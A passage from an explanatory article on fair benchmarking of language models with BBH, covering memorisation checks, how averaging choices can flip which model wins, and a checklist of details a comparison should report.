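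For the algorithmic tasks, researchers could generate new questions with the program that produced the originals and see whether scores fall. A drop would suggest that a model had memorised the public questions. If scores didn't fall, that would rule out memorisation, but the model might still have been trained on the same kind of question. Such training isn't necessarily cheating, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

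### The same answers, a different winner

Two models can change places without changing a single answer. Suppose models A and B have these scores, the same on every task within a group:

| Group | Tasks | Subsets | A, % | B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option tasks | 8 | 8 | 85 | 75 |
| Logical deduction and tracking | 2 | 6 | 80 | 50 |
| All other tasks | 13 | 13 | 60 | 72 |

The overall result depends on how someone combines them:

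| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 23 tasks | 70.4 | 71.1 | B |
| Average over 27 subsets | 71.9 | 68.0 | A |
| Average over 19 tasks, without the four free-answer tasks | 72.6 | 70.9 | A |
| Average over 23 tasks, corrected for guessing | 61.1 | 58.6 | A |

Averaging over subsets helps A because logical deduction and tracking then count three times each. Leaving out the free-answer tasks removes four tasks on which B leads by 12 points. Correcting for guessing increases A's lead on the two-option tasks from 10 to 20 points, because only the range between 50% and 100% counts there. B's 12-point lead on the free-answer tasks doesn't change.

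None of these methods is wrong. An average over tasks suits someone who cares equally about each skill, and the correction is useful when some of the models may be guessing. But a developer could make either model look better by trying all four methods and publishing only the most favorable result.

### The minimum for a fair comparison

Comparisons are safest when the same team tests every model. When that isn't possible, a team can check its procedure against published results, as Yandex does. Yandex first tries to reproduce the published scores of other companies' models, investigates any difference in either direction, and then chooses a protocol that comes reasonably close. This shows that the team has understood the original test, but it could also carry over settings that the original developer chose to favour its own model.

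Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) uses a short protocol for an Arabic leaderboard, with zero-shot prompts, only instruction-tuned models and at most 1,000 random questions per subset. CRFM turned off thinking mode where it was optional and excluded models that can't run without it. This makes the remaining models easier to compare but leaves out some reasoning models. Reporting BBH results separately with and without thinking would avoid excluding them.

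A zero-shot BBH comparison should report at least the following for each model:

- the exact version, whether it is a base or tuned model, and whether a thinking mode was on
- the full prompt, including the system message and any request for steps
- the output limit and how the model chose its words, since both affect long answers
- the rules for reading answers, and the share of replies in which the program found none
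- the score and number of questions for every subset, so that readers can calculate any average themselves
- the averaging method and the chance rates used in any correction
- what the developer did to keep BIG-Bench material out of training and tuning data
- the model's answer to each question, which lets others check whether a small lead is more than luck
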